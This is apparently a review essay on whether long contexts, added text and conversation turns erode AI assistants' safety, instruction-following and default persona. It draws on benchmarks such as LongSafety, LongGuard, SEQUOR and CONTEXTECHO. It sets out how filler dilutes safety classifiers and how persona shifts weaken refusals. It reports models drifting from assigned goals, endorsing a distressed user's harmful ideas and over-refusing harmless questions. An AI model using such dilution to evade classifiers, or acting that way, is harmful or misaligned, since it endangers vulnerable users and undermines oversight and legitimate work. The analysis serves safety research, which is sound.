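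Lu and colleagues varied the filler while keeping its length the same. For *LongSafety*, 46 annotators collected web documents on risky subjects and wrote an instruction for each case, such as rewriting a patient's symptoms to make a mild fever look severe for personal gain. *LongSafety* has 1,543 cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words. A language-model judge decided whether each response was safe, and a response could be safe without being a refusal. A second model helped the judge by analysing the risks of the instruction, and a third by summarizing the document. Together, the three models labelled 92 percent of a test set correctly.

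All 16 models were less safe with the document than with the instruction alone. The safety rate fell from 94.0 to 76.8 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 73.7 to 40.4 for GPT-4o and from 74.2 to 13.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. These drops overstate the effect, because the scoring was stricter for long inputs. The researchers tested each instruction twice with the document, once before it and once after it, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. The instruction alone had to pass only once. If the two results were independent, Llama would score 55 percent under the stricter rule (0.742 squared) even if the document had no effect. That would account for 19 of the 61 points it lost, which still leaves a large drop.

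To find out what caused the fall in safety, the researchers took 400 of the cases and compared the original, relevant document with an irrelevant document and with random words, all of the same length. They tested two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models. All four were least safe with the relevant document, and irrelevant documents and random words gave similar results. The relevant document reduced safety much more than the other two contexts in the GPT-4o models, but the three contexts differed little in the Llama models, which implies that random words alone caused most of the fall in those models.

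The result also helps explain why, in the researchers' other experiment, the Llama models kept getting less safe as the relevant documents grew longer. If random words lower a Llama model's safety nearly as much as relevant text does, the documents' risky subject is probably not the main cause. Llama 3.1 is therefore the clearest case so far of an assistant becoming less safe because of added text, regardless of the text's content.

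Irrelevant documents in ordinary prose gave much the same result as random words, so the effect probably isn't due to random words looking like a damaged file. The contexts averaged only a few thousand words, so running out of space in a 128,000-token window can't have caused it either. The finding is still limited, because the models date from 2024 and a safety score doesn't measure whether the responses were competent.

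For GPT-4o, content mattered more than length. A relevant document may supply material for the harmful answer and also make the request look like routine work on a text. For example, a request to summarize a report on money laundering resembles one an honest compliance officer would make.

### Harmful requests inside novels

Newer assistants were mostly unaffected by irrelevant text in a similar test, a control condition in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026). This control suits the present question better than the paper's main experiment does. The researchers took 100 plainly harmful requests and inserted each one, word for word, at a random point in unrelated books. A neutral instruction at the end asked the model to describe the procedure. In the short version, the model saw only the request and that instruction.

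All 15 models were safe every time in the short version. The average fell to 96 percent with 16,000 tokens of books and 95 percent with 64,000. Nine models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were still at 98 percent or above at 64,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1 fell to 91 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did far worse than any other model, falling to 72 percent at 16,000 tokens and 55 percent at 64,000. The other fourteen models averaged 97 percent at 64,000 tokens.

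Gemini 3 Flash's drop from 100 to 55 percent on 100 requests is far outside the margin of error, so something about the books affected it. One possible cause is length. Another is that a request in the middle of a novel could be mistaken for part of the story. Gemini lost 28 points over the first 16,000 tokens, where both the length and the setting changed, and 17 more over the next 48,000. The second drop is better evidence for an effect of length, because the request was inside a book at both lengths.

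The other models' high scores are less conclusive than they look because a response counted as safe unless the judge gave it the top mark for fulfilling the harmful request. This means a model that overlooked the request also counted as safe. When Fu and colleagues hid harmless requests in the same way, the open model gpt-oss-20b recovered 95 percent of them with no added text but only 75 percent at 64,000 tokens. Its 99 percent safety score at that length may therefore include harmful requests it never found.

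At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 was safe on all 100 harmful requests inside the novels, but it also declined 70 percent of the harmless questions about the invented encyclopedia. The surrounding texts were very different, so it may not have declined harmless requests inside the novels. But without testing that, we can't tell whether its perfect safety score reflects good judgment.

### Detecting harm: a split between length and dilution

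Developers also use safety classifiers, usually small language models, to notice harm. A service can run one on both the user's prompt and the assistant's response. A classifier doesn't have to help the user with a task, so testing one separates noticing harm from deciding to refuse.

In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues tested 15 such classifiers, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting. They took labelled passages from 17 public collections and surrounded each with Wikipedia text, bringing the total to between 256 and 32,768 words. To keep the added text harmless, they first discarded any chunk that at least one of a group of classifiers flagged. In a second set, they filled the space with copies of the unsafe passage, which adds length without diluting the unsafe content.

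| What fills the space | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

The second row gives the estimated effect of length without dilution, about 18 points. Subtracting that from the total fall in the first row leaves 33 points, or about 65 percent of the fall, for dilution.

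On very long inputs, the classifiers mostly called everything safe rather than erring at random, since their accuracy on safe passages fell by only 1.3 points on average. For a system meant to stop harm, missing harmful passages is a worse error than flagging safe ones.

The split is less exact than the subtraction suggests, because repeating a passage may do more than add length. A 100-word passage appears more than 300 times in a text of 32,768 words, so a classifier that misses one copy might catch another. If the extra copies helped, the true effect of length is greater than 18 points. But so much repetition is also strange. It could confuse the classifier, which would make length look more harmful than it is, or prompt an unsafe verdict, which would make length look less harmful. Repeating safe passages would have shown whether repetition affects the verdict, but the experiment used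 only unsafe ones.

Length's share of the combined effect also depends on the scale of measurement, though dilution is the larger cause on either scale. The classifiers kept 79 percent of their original detection rate with copies and 33 percent with Wikipedia text. If length and dilution each multiply the detection rate by some factor, length accounts for about 21 percent of the combined effect (on a logarithmic scale) instead of 35 percent.

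The 18-point drop is also an average over 15 classifiers that behaved very differently. Chen and colleagues examined the internal calculations of six of them and reported no fall in detection when copies filled the space. If those six lost nothing, the other nine lost about 30 points on average. Length alone therefore reduced detection severely in some classifiers and hardly at all in others, perhaps because some reached the maximum length they were built for.

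The spread is just as wide with Wikipedia text:

| Classifier | Unsafe detected, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe passages passed, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 95.3% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 77.8% |
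| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 79.9% |

At the greatest length, ShieldGemma passed every text, safe or not. Almost 40 percent of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and these counted as errors on both safe and unsafe texts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the largest of the group, lost only 15 points, so a classifier can keep most of its ability when a text is more than a hundred times as long.

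### Inside the classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested whether the Wikipedia text diluted attention by measuring how much of the attention from the last token before each verdict went to the unsafe passage. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, most of it Wikipedia text, that share fell by a factor of three to five in all six classifiers. The input had grown by a factor of 128, so the attention heads still strongly favoured the unsafe passage over the surrounding text, but not by enough to offset the growth. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the space instead, attention to unsafe text rose.

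A classifier scores "unsafe" and "safe" and chooses the higher one. With Wikipedia text, the lead of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank as the text grew, and in several classifiers it often turned negative, meaning they chose "safe". With copies, the lead did not shrink systematically. Across the six classifiers and eight lengths, attention, lead and detection were correlated even after adjusting for length, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83.

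To test whether lost attention caused the missed detections or was only correlated with them, the researchers also hid parts of the text from the classifiers. With nothing hidden, the classifiers detected 47.8 percent of unsafe passages in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage and the fixed instructions, detection rose to 70.2 percent. When they left the same amount of harmless text visible instead of the unsafe passage, the classifiers gave an unsafe verdict 24.0 percent of the time.

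The first of these results shows that the harmless text lowered detection. The second shows that shortening the input is not enough by itself, but leaves open whether shortening also helped. Chen and colleagues take it as proof that detection recovered because the unsafe evidence was kept and not because the input was shorter. It can't prove that, since hiding the unsafe passage was bound to lower detection. The classifiers also flagged harm 24 percent of the time with no unsafe passage in view, so some of their successes in long texts were probably false alarms too, and not cases of noticing the unsafe passage.

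A narrower intervention strengthened attention to the unsafe passage in the 5 percent of heads that picked it out most consistently. Doubling that attention raised detection by 1.5 points, and multiplying it by eight raised detection by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had no effect. These results are direct evidence that attention in the selected heads affects the verdict. But hiding the harmless text raised detection by 22 points, so diluted attention in these heads explains only part of the failure.

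### Which harmless text, and where

Detection also fell with filler other than English Wikipedia text. In a test of 800 passages with the same six classifiers, average detection fell by 41 points as length increased from 256 to 32,768 words when real chatbot conversations surrounded the passage, by 35 points with computer code and by 33 points with Chinese Wikipedia text. All of this filler was meaningful text, so the experiments do not show how random words or blanks would affect detection.

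The classifiers detected the unsafe passage 2 to 4 points more often when the surrounding articles were on a similar subject than when the articles were random. The dilution formula predicts the opposite, because text resembling the unsafe passage should compete with it more strongly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a related subject keeps the classifier sensitive to risk. In *LongSafety*, however, relevant documents made assistants less safe, possibly because an assistant also has to decide whether to help, and a document on the subject gives it information it can use in its answer.

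The position of the unsafe passage made a much larger difference. In prompts of about 16,000 words, classifiers detected unsafe passages at the very beginning or end 31 points more often than passages in between, compared with 7 points in prompts of 256 words. Total length and the share of unsafe text were the same for both positions, so neither explains the gap. The classifiers may be relying on patterns learned from short prompts, in which the request is never far from either end.

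### From classifiers back to assistants

These results apply only partly to assistants. The classifiers have 4 to 20 billion parameters, and their developers trained them almost entirely on short texts. They also had to find a harmful passage in a long document, whereas a user normally asks an assistant directly, often at the end of the conversation. Most assistants in the test with novels avoided harmful answers even when the request appeared at a random point.

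Classifiers still affect what users see, because a commercial service may use them to block a request before or after the model processes it. Hadeliya and colleagues could not separate the effects of a provider's filter from the model's own behavior, so the filter may have caused some of the shifts they measured.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured correct refusals separately from help with acceptable requests. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 50 computer security tasks, each with three stages: explaining a flaw in a program, demonstrating it, and exploiting it. In one condition each stage began with an empty context, and in the other the model kept its work from the earlier stages. Keeping the context lowered the rate of correct refusals by 3.9 percentage points, or three of 77 requests, but did not change how often the model helped with requests it should have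 accepted.

The total changed little, but the source of the refusals shifted. With an empty context, the provider's filter stopped 43 requests and the model refused one. With the earlier work in the context, the filter stopped 35 and the model refused six. Dilution in a classifier would produce such a drop in filter stops, while the model became, if anything, slightly more willing to refuse. These differences come from a single run and could easily be due to chance. The added text was also the model's own work on the same flaw, not irrelevant filler.

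## Do instructions lose their hold as a conversation grows?

Developers usually use a system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the context, to tell a chatbot how to behave. Unlike a trained tendency to refuse requests, a system prompt is text in the context, so later messages can dilute its influence. If length alone weakens anything a model does, it should weaken compliance with these instructions.

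In February 2024, Li and colleagues reported an experiment in which chatbots drifted from their instructions as a conversation grew. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. One might be told to be joyful and the other to reply only in French. At each round, the researchers put a set question to the model in a separate copy of the conversation, and a program scored the answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French. Across 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B drifted markedly from its instruction within the eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 also drifted.

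The model gradually took up its partner's instruction, so that instruction was an obvious possible cause. Li and colleagues repeated the test with no system prompt for the partner and concluded that the instruction was not the cause. Their test doesn't rule out the partner's messages, however. A chatbot with no instructions writes in English, and several rounds of English are some evidence that the conversation is an English one.

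### Attention drops between turns

Li and colleagues proposed that the model's attention to the system prompt decays as the conversation grows, and that this decay makes the model follow the prompt less. This doesn't easily explain what they found in a smaller LLaMA-2 model, where attention to the prompt dropped between turns but hardly changed within a reply.

Some of each drop could be dilution, because the partner's whole message arrives between the model's replies. But the model's own words should dilute the prompt just as much, and they hardly did. So the pattern fits changes of turn better than the token count.

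Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In a simplified model, a chatbot's own text stays within the narrow range of directions that its context already covers, while another speaker's text can fall outside that range and widen it. If that is right, the loss of hold depends on how much unfamiliar text another speaker has added, which is partly a matter of content. The evidence is thin, however. The published curves come from one attention head in 12 conversations, and the researchers observed the behavioural drift in a model ten times larger. They acknowledge that they showed only that falling attention and drift occur together.

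*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a similar test with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to answer in French while the user wrote in English for eight turns. The share of French was 90 percent at first and between 81 and 87 percent afterwards, and 78 percent of the conversations stayed in French throughout. This looks more like a single early drop than a steady decline, although 32 conversations are too few to be sure. Extra attention to the instruction seemed to help, which gives some support to the attention account.

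### Fifty turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models over 50 turns. A simulated user asked everyday questions and set constraints taken from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns. A language-model judge checked whether each reply met every constraint in force. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite performed best overall.

| Constraints the user set | Average fall in compliance, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
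|---|---|---|
| One, at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three, at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63 percent partly reflects the number of constraints, since the first reply had to meet one and the last had to meet three. A model that meets each constraint 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all three in only 51 percent of replies.

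Once the third constraint had arrived, models that received the constraints one at a time did worse than they did at the same turn with all three from the start. The two conversations had the same number of turns and constraints, so neither length nor the number of constraints explains the gap. The age of the instructions doesn't explain it either, because the constraints that arrived one at a time were on average more recent. Canaverde and colleagues suspect that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new ones. Models may also be influenced by the replies written before a constraint arrived, which are all examples of an assistant not following it.

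In another version, the user replaced the old constraint with a new one every ten turns. Compliance returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, so forty turns of accumulated text had not caused a general loss of the ability to follow instructions. After each replacement, compliance tended to fall faster than it had after the first turn. The longer context may have caused this, but so may the replaced constraints and the replies that had obeyed them, which were still in the context.

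Some models may have lost the constraint altogether in the single-constraint test, because the researchers dropped the oldest text when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. Dropped text cannot explain the 27 percent fall in the version with random changes, where no active constraint was more than 15 turns old. But constraints sometimes accumulated in that version, so later replies may have had more of them to satisfy.

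### Ten turns

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no decline in shorter conversations. It gave 14 models 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns, with one to three formatting rules stated along the way. Each model wrote only the final reply, which programs checked. The share of tasks solved rose by an estimated 0.53 percentage points with each additional turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.4. Models broke rules from the opening message no more often than rules stated more recently.

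Models passed 33 percent of tasks with one rule, 21 percent with two and 13 percent with three. The share of individual rules they satisfied stayed between 33 and 40 percent, so each rule was about as hard to follow as before, but adding rules made the models more likely to break at least one.

Models also fail to follow all their instructions when there is no conversation. Eliav put between 10 and 160 rules in a single prompt, and by 80 rules none of the five models tested produced a perfect response.

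Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) also found no effect of length in *AttuneBench*, but their benchmark hardly tests whether instructions persist, because the researchers restated the questions at every turn. Models read 200 real conversations and predicted how the human participant felt and which replies that person preferred. Overall scores did not differ reliably between conversations of up to six turns and longer ones. Only 38 conversations were longer, and none went past 11 turns, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

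One of Lubrano and colleagues' measures, accuracy in judging what the original chatbot had done, fell from 86.6 percent in the first third of conversations to 83.2 percent in the last. They suggest that topics drifted or became more ambiguous, which would have made the later questions harder.

### Why both results can be right

The difference in range explains some of the disagreement. If the single-constraint decline in *SEQUOR* was steady, it would be about 0.15 points per turn when scaled to the roughly 26 percent of tasks that models solved in *COMPLEXIF*. That is well inside the interval that Xu and colleagues report. Their result rules out a steep early decline but not a slow one that becomes obvious only after dozens of turns.

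The two benchmarks also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In *SEQUOR*, each model continued from its own replies, so one that broke a constraint stayed in the context as an example of breaking it. In *COMPLEXIF*, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written the earlier replies in advance, so the tested model could not add its own mistakes to the context. If a model's own mistakes lead to further instruction drift, *COMPLEXIF* would mostly hide that effect.

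The effect of an instruction's age is harder to isolate. An instruction in the opening message is as old as the conversation, so a test that uses only such instructions cannot separate age from conversation length. Xu and colleagues also tested some rules given later. Compliance with those rules did not consistently decline with age either, but the test covered only a few turns.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) most clearly separates the effect of additional turns from the effect of competing instructions. Models scored 0.778 when the user stated the whole request in one turn. They scored 0.734 in a long conversation where the user stated the final request first and then only confirmed that nothing had changed, and 0.469 in conversations with the same number of turns where the user kept revising the request.

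The additional turns therefore lowered performance by 0.044 and the revisions lowered it by 0.265, about six times as much. Models also did far better in the conversation without revisions, even though the request was oldest there. The comparison is imperfect because bland confirmations compete little with the request, and the researchers matched the length of the user's messages but not necessarily the model's. Still, it is strong evidence that most of the decline came from having to work out which of several requests was current.

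Competition can also weaken adherence to instructions in a short conversation. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports that pressure from the user reduced adherence to a creative brief within six turns, when the context filled at most 6.3 percent of the window. Some of that reduction may be the model reasonably giving priority to the user's latest message.

### More tokens without more turns

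In all of these conversations, tokens and turns increased together. A test that separated them would keep the number of turns at ten and vary the length of each message from, say, 50 to 5,000 tokens. *MT-PingEval* (2026) does the reverse, dividing a fixed number of tokens into different numbers of turns, but it measures how well two models cooperate in games, not whether they keep following an instruction.

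*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. McMillan told coding agents to begin every function they wrote or changed with a particular comment. The instruction was in a file that the agents read at the start of each session, and McMillan padded that file to between 25 and 500 lines. The coding tasks stayed the same, so the padding added tokens without adding turns. File length had no detectable effect on compliance. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were ten to twenty times more likely if length had no effect than if it had one. However, 500 lines is a small fraction of a modern context window.

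With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it included the comment fell by about 5.6 percent. At that rate, an agent that starts by including the comment 90 percent of the time would include it about 79 percent of the time after 15 more functions. The actual decline was uneven. Much of it came in the first three or four functions, and it appeared in two of the three tasks long enough to show it. McMillan found the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. The agent may have omitted the comment once and then copied its own code, but the growing context or the growing distance from the instruction could also explain the decline.

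One of McMillan's results is some evidence against the idea that competing instructions are what weaken earlier ones. A second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, and this direct contradiction made no detectable difference either. The agent may have given a specific rule with a stated purpose more weight than a general preference for clean code. The wording and apparent authority of a competing instruction probably affect whether it interferes.

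### Agents that lose their goal

An agent's goal is an instruction that it has to follow through a long series of actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the system prompt told the agent to minimize carbon emissions, but to pursue profit for a while first. The agent then had to return to minimizing emissions while receiving emails and news articles that encouraged it to keep pursuing profit. The researchers measured goal drift by how much money the agent put into, or left in, stocks that didn't serve its assigned goal.

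The models drifted more when the profit phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old holdings.

A longer profit phase adds tokens, turns and examples of seeking profit together. To isolate the effect of token count, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than with the real history and rose only slightly as the message grew, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old holdings. This strongly suggests that the drift came mainly from the content of the history, although a repeated token draws little attention and ordinary prose might have caused more drift.

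The researchers suspected that the agents were imitating their own earlier actions. They replaced those actions with random strings, and drift increased with the number of strings. But an agent that copies these strings cannot trade, and failing to trade counts as drift. The result therefore shows that agents imitate their history, but not that they adopt a new goal from it.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of imitation on newer models. These models barely drifted over 30 steps of their own when pressured to abandon a profit goal. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Both histories were 30 steps long, so the number of steps cannot explain why Qwen3-235B and Gemini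 2.5 Flash drifted more after taking over. However, all the inherited histories came from a single run of GPT-4o mini.

Length may still play a part. When the agents had to switch goals partway through, most models drifted more after a first phase of 32 steps than after one of 16, and Menon and colleagues suggest context length may be responsible. But the longer phase contained twice as many examples of pursuing the earlier goal. Several models recognized the new goal and bought the right stocks but did not sell the old ones, so they may have executed the goal badly more than lost track of it.

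Keeping to a goal can also be bad judgment. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to rank emergency-room patients by whether they had insurance. As the simulation ran, critically ill patients died and administrators urged the agents to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept ranking by insurance, which the study counts as resistance to drift. But an agent that changed its ranking would have had a very good reason in its context, so it would be wrong to call the change "erosion".

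## Does the assistant's persona drift with length or with subject?

A system prompt can tell a chatbot to play a pirate, but a chatbot has a default persona even without an assigned role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises the usual explanation for drift from an assigned role, which is that the growing conversation outweighs the original instruction. That explanation applies less clearly to the default persona, which comes from training.

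### Measuring the assistant from the inside

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's default persona in its activations, the vectors that represent each token as it passes through the layers. (A different Lu led *LongSafety*.) They used three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

They first had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Each character had five system prompts and answered the same 240 questions, which made 1,200 replies. The researchers discarded replies in which the model did not take on the role and averaged the activations of the rest at a middle layer, which gave a vector for the character. They did the same for the model behaving normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

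*v* = (average for the default assistant) − (average over the characters)

A new reply with average activations *h* has the position *h* · *v* / |*v*|, and a higher position means a more assistant-like reply. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for the assistant and (1, 2) for the characters. The difference *v* is then (4, 0), so only the first number affects a reply's position. A reply with activations (4, 9) has position 4, close to the assistant's 5, even though its second number is far from the average of 2.

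The axis seems to capture a real feature of the models. When the researchers looked for the main way the characters differed, without singling out the assistant, they found a similar direction in all three models. It ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. Pushing activations along the axis also changed behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

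### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns. Another language model played the user, and the model under test had no system prompt. The conversations covered four domains, with 100 in each: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophy about AI.

The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They moved well away from that range in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three different models played the user. The conversations had the same maximum number of turns, so turns alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers did not match token counts, but the coding conversations are unlikely to have been so much shorter that length explains the difference.

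To find out what shifted the models' position, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The latest user message predicted that position well, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) of 0.53 to 0.77 depending on the model. It predicted the change from the previous reply poorly, with an *R*² of 0.10.

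Those two figures help distinguish three simple accounts of drift. Let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the model's position at turn *t* and *m*<sub>t</sub> the user's message.

| Account | Position at turn *t* | Does the latest message predict position? | Does it predict the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length wears the persona down | *a* − *b* · *t* | Poorly | Poorly |
| Each message adds a push | *p*<sub>t−1</sub> + *g*(*m*<sub>t</sub>) | Partly | Well |
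| Each message sets the position afresh | *f*(*m*<sub>t</sub>) | Well | Poorly, if successive messages are alike |

The results fit the last row. The low figure for change is evidence against a persona that moves a little further with each provocative message. It is compatible with erosion by length, because if every turn lowered the position by the same amount, the message would not help predict the change. The high figure for position is evidence against erosion by length. If length were eroding the persona, a request for a checklist should get a less assistant-like reply at turn 14 than at turn 2, and the content of the request should matter much less than its place in the conversation.

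This evidence is limited because a user's message depends on the conversation before it, as Lu and colleagues partly acknowledge. A desperate message at turn 14 may partly reflect what the model said at turn 10, so the analysis may attribute some of the earlier conversation's effect to the latest message. Between 23 and 47 percent of the variation also remains unexplained, so length could still have a modest effect. A more direct test would give the model the same message after two turns and after fourteen.

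Models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits or practical advice. They drifted away when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, asked what their experience was like, requested a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress.

In one conversation, Qwen recovered its assistant persona as the context grew. The user began by casting Qwen as a broker of inside information, and its position moved far from the assistant end. The user then asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the position returned to the normal range. When the user next asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions. This is only one conversation, but if length eroded the persona, Qwen should have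 drifted further from the assistant end as the conversation continued.

Other conversations look much more like slow erosion. Llama was cautious at first with a simulated user who was growing attached to it, then drifted gradually away from the assistant persona. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. In another conversation, Qwen went from hedging about AI consciousness to assuring a user whose relatives were worried about him that he was not losing touch with reality. Holding the models' activations within their normal range prevented both failures. But both users' messages became more extreme over the conversation, so a model that responded only to the latest message would also have declined gradually.

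### Harmful answers after a single turn

A shift in persona matters more if it makes a model less safe. Lu and colleagues tested whether it does with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 characters and answered one of ten harmless questions. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

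Position accounts for only 15 to 27 percent of the variation, based on the squared correlation. The character also matters. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end. Every conversation had only two turns, so a persona can evidently shift far enough to weaken refusals with almost no accumulated text.

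None of the three models was a leading model even when the work appeared in January 2026, and none reasoned before answering. The users were also simulated, so real people might shift a model's persona more or less than these conversations suggest.

### Drift whatever the topic

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found drift that subject does not explain. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, represented each reply as a vector, and subtracted the average vector for its topic. When models debated copies of themselves, different models' conversations started out similar but diverged over the turns, and each model ended in its own region of the vector space whatever the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, commented on the conversation itself far more than the others. The pattern also appeared when the models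 had no side to defend.

Something besides the subject therefore changes over a conversation. It may not be length, because each turn also added a reply for the models to read, and there was no comparison with filler of the same length. The debates between different models suggest that those replies have a large effect. On average, GPT-4.1 nano ended about two-thirds of the way from its own usual end point to its partner's, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. A model that debates its own copy reads replies with its own habits at every turn, which could amplify a small tendency.

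Ko and Geiping recount an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In over 90 percent of open-ended conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from discussing philosophy to expressing gratitude to each other, and ended in symbolic exchanges. Few human users would keep such a conversation going, so the case is weak evidence of how the persona holds up in ordinary use.

### Real sessions with coding agents

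Fifteen or twenty turns is short compared with the work people now give coding agents. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding et al., first released in May 2026) uses real agent sessions, and its collection has since grown to 57 sessions from 29 people. Most of its questions about drift concern one main session of 9,643 steps, where a step is a message from either the user or the agent.

The researchers forked the session at chosen points and asked each copy one of 25 personal questions, such as "Are we friends?" or "Do you ever get tired?" Claude Sonnet 4.6, seeing only the question and the answer, scored each answer from 0, for a committed first-person claim with no hedging, to 3, for a typical assistant's answer that disclaims personal preferences. Asked for its favourite programming language after filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had no personal preferences and then discussed Python's merits, which scored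 3. Late in the real session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant", which scored 0.

The filler was placeholder text in the style of "lorem ipsum" that matched the real session in length and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. Ding and colleagues measured this gap in 23 models with the five questions closest to coding, mostly averaging over 12 checkpoints.

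In 17 of the 23 models, the gap was at least 0.30 points. It ranged from 1.00 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which was tested at only one checkpoint, to −0.15 for Cohere's small Command R7B. Models from the same developer differed greatly, with a gap of 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1.

A gap near zero doesn't always mean that a model kept to the assistant's manner. Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already stating preferences freely and its score couldn't fall much further. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of stability, scoring 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the real session.

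### Present early, or built up?

Drift may build up with each stretch of conversation, or it may be set early, when a model picks up a manner from the opening of a session and keeps it. To tell these apart, Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at short intervals near the start of the main session. The table gives the drift gap for some of these tests, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points for the first three models and somewhat less for Opus.

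| Steps into the session | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 drifted after a single step, and the other two models that drifted had done so by step 25. After that, the gaps rose and fell without a clear trend. Drift was therefore fully present by step 100, the first of the 12 checkpoints in the main test, and it did not build up over the thousands of later steps. Compaction did not reliably remove it.

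The early onset is strong evidence that drift doesn't need a long context. The flat line afterwards is weaker evidence about length, because the models did not read the whole session. The researchers cut the test contexts to about 30,000 characters, perhaps 8,000 tokens, so a context from step 8,800 held no more text than one from step 1,300. The flat line shows that a later excerpt is no worse than an earlier one of the same size, but by itself it doesn't show what ten times as much text would do.

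Early drift fits the idea that a model infers from its context what kind of text it is continuing. A single page of commands and error messages may be enough for the model to recognize a working session between an engineer and an agent, and later pages would add little evidence.

Two further controls support this reading. Shuffled sessions and unrelated real sessions lowered scores about as much as the original session did, so the order and specific content of the original work were not the cause. All of these texts share the vocabulary and brisk manner of real working sessions. The activity may not need to be coding, since Sonnet 4.5 also drifted by 0.37 in a manuscript-writing session and by 0.62 in a document-work session, compared with 0.63 in the main session.

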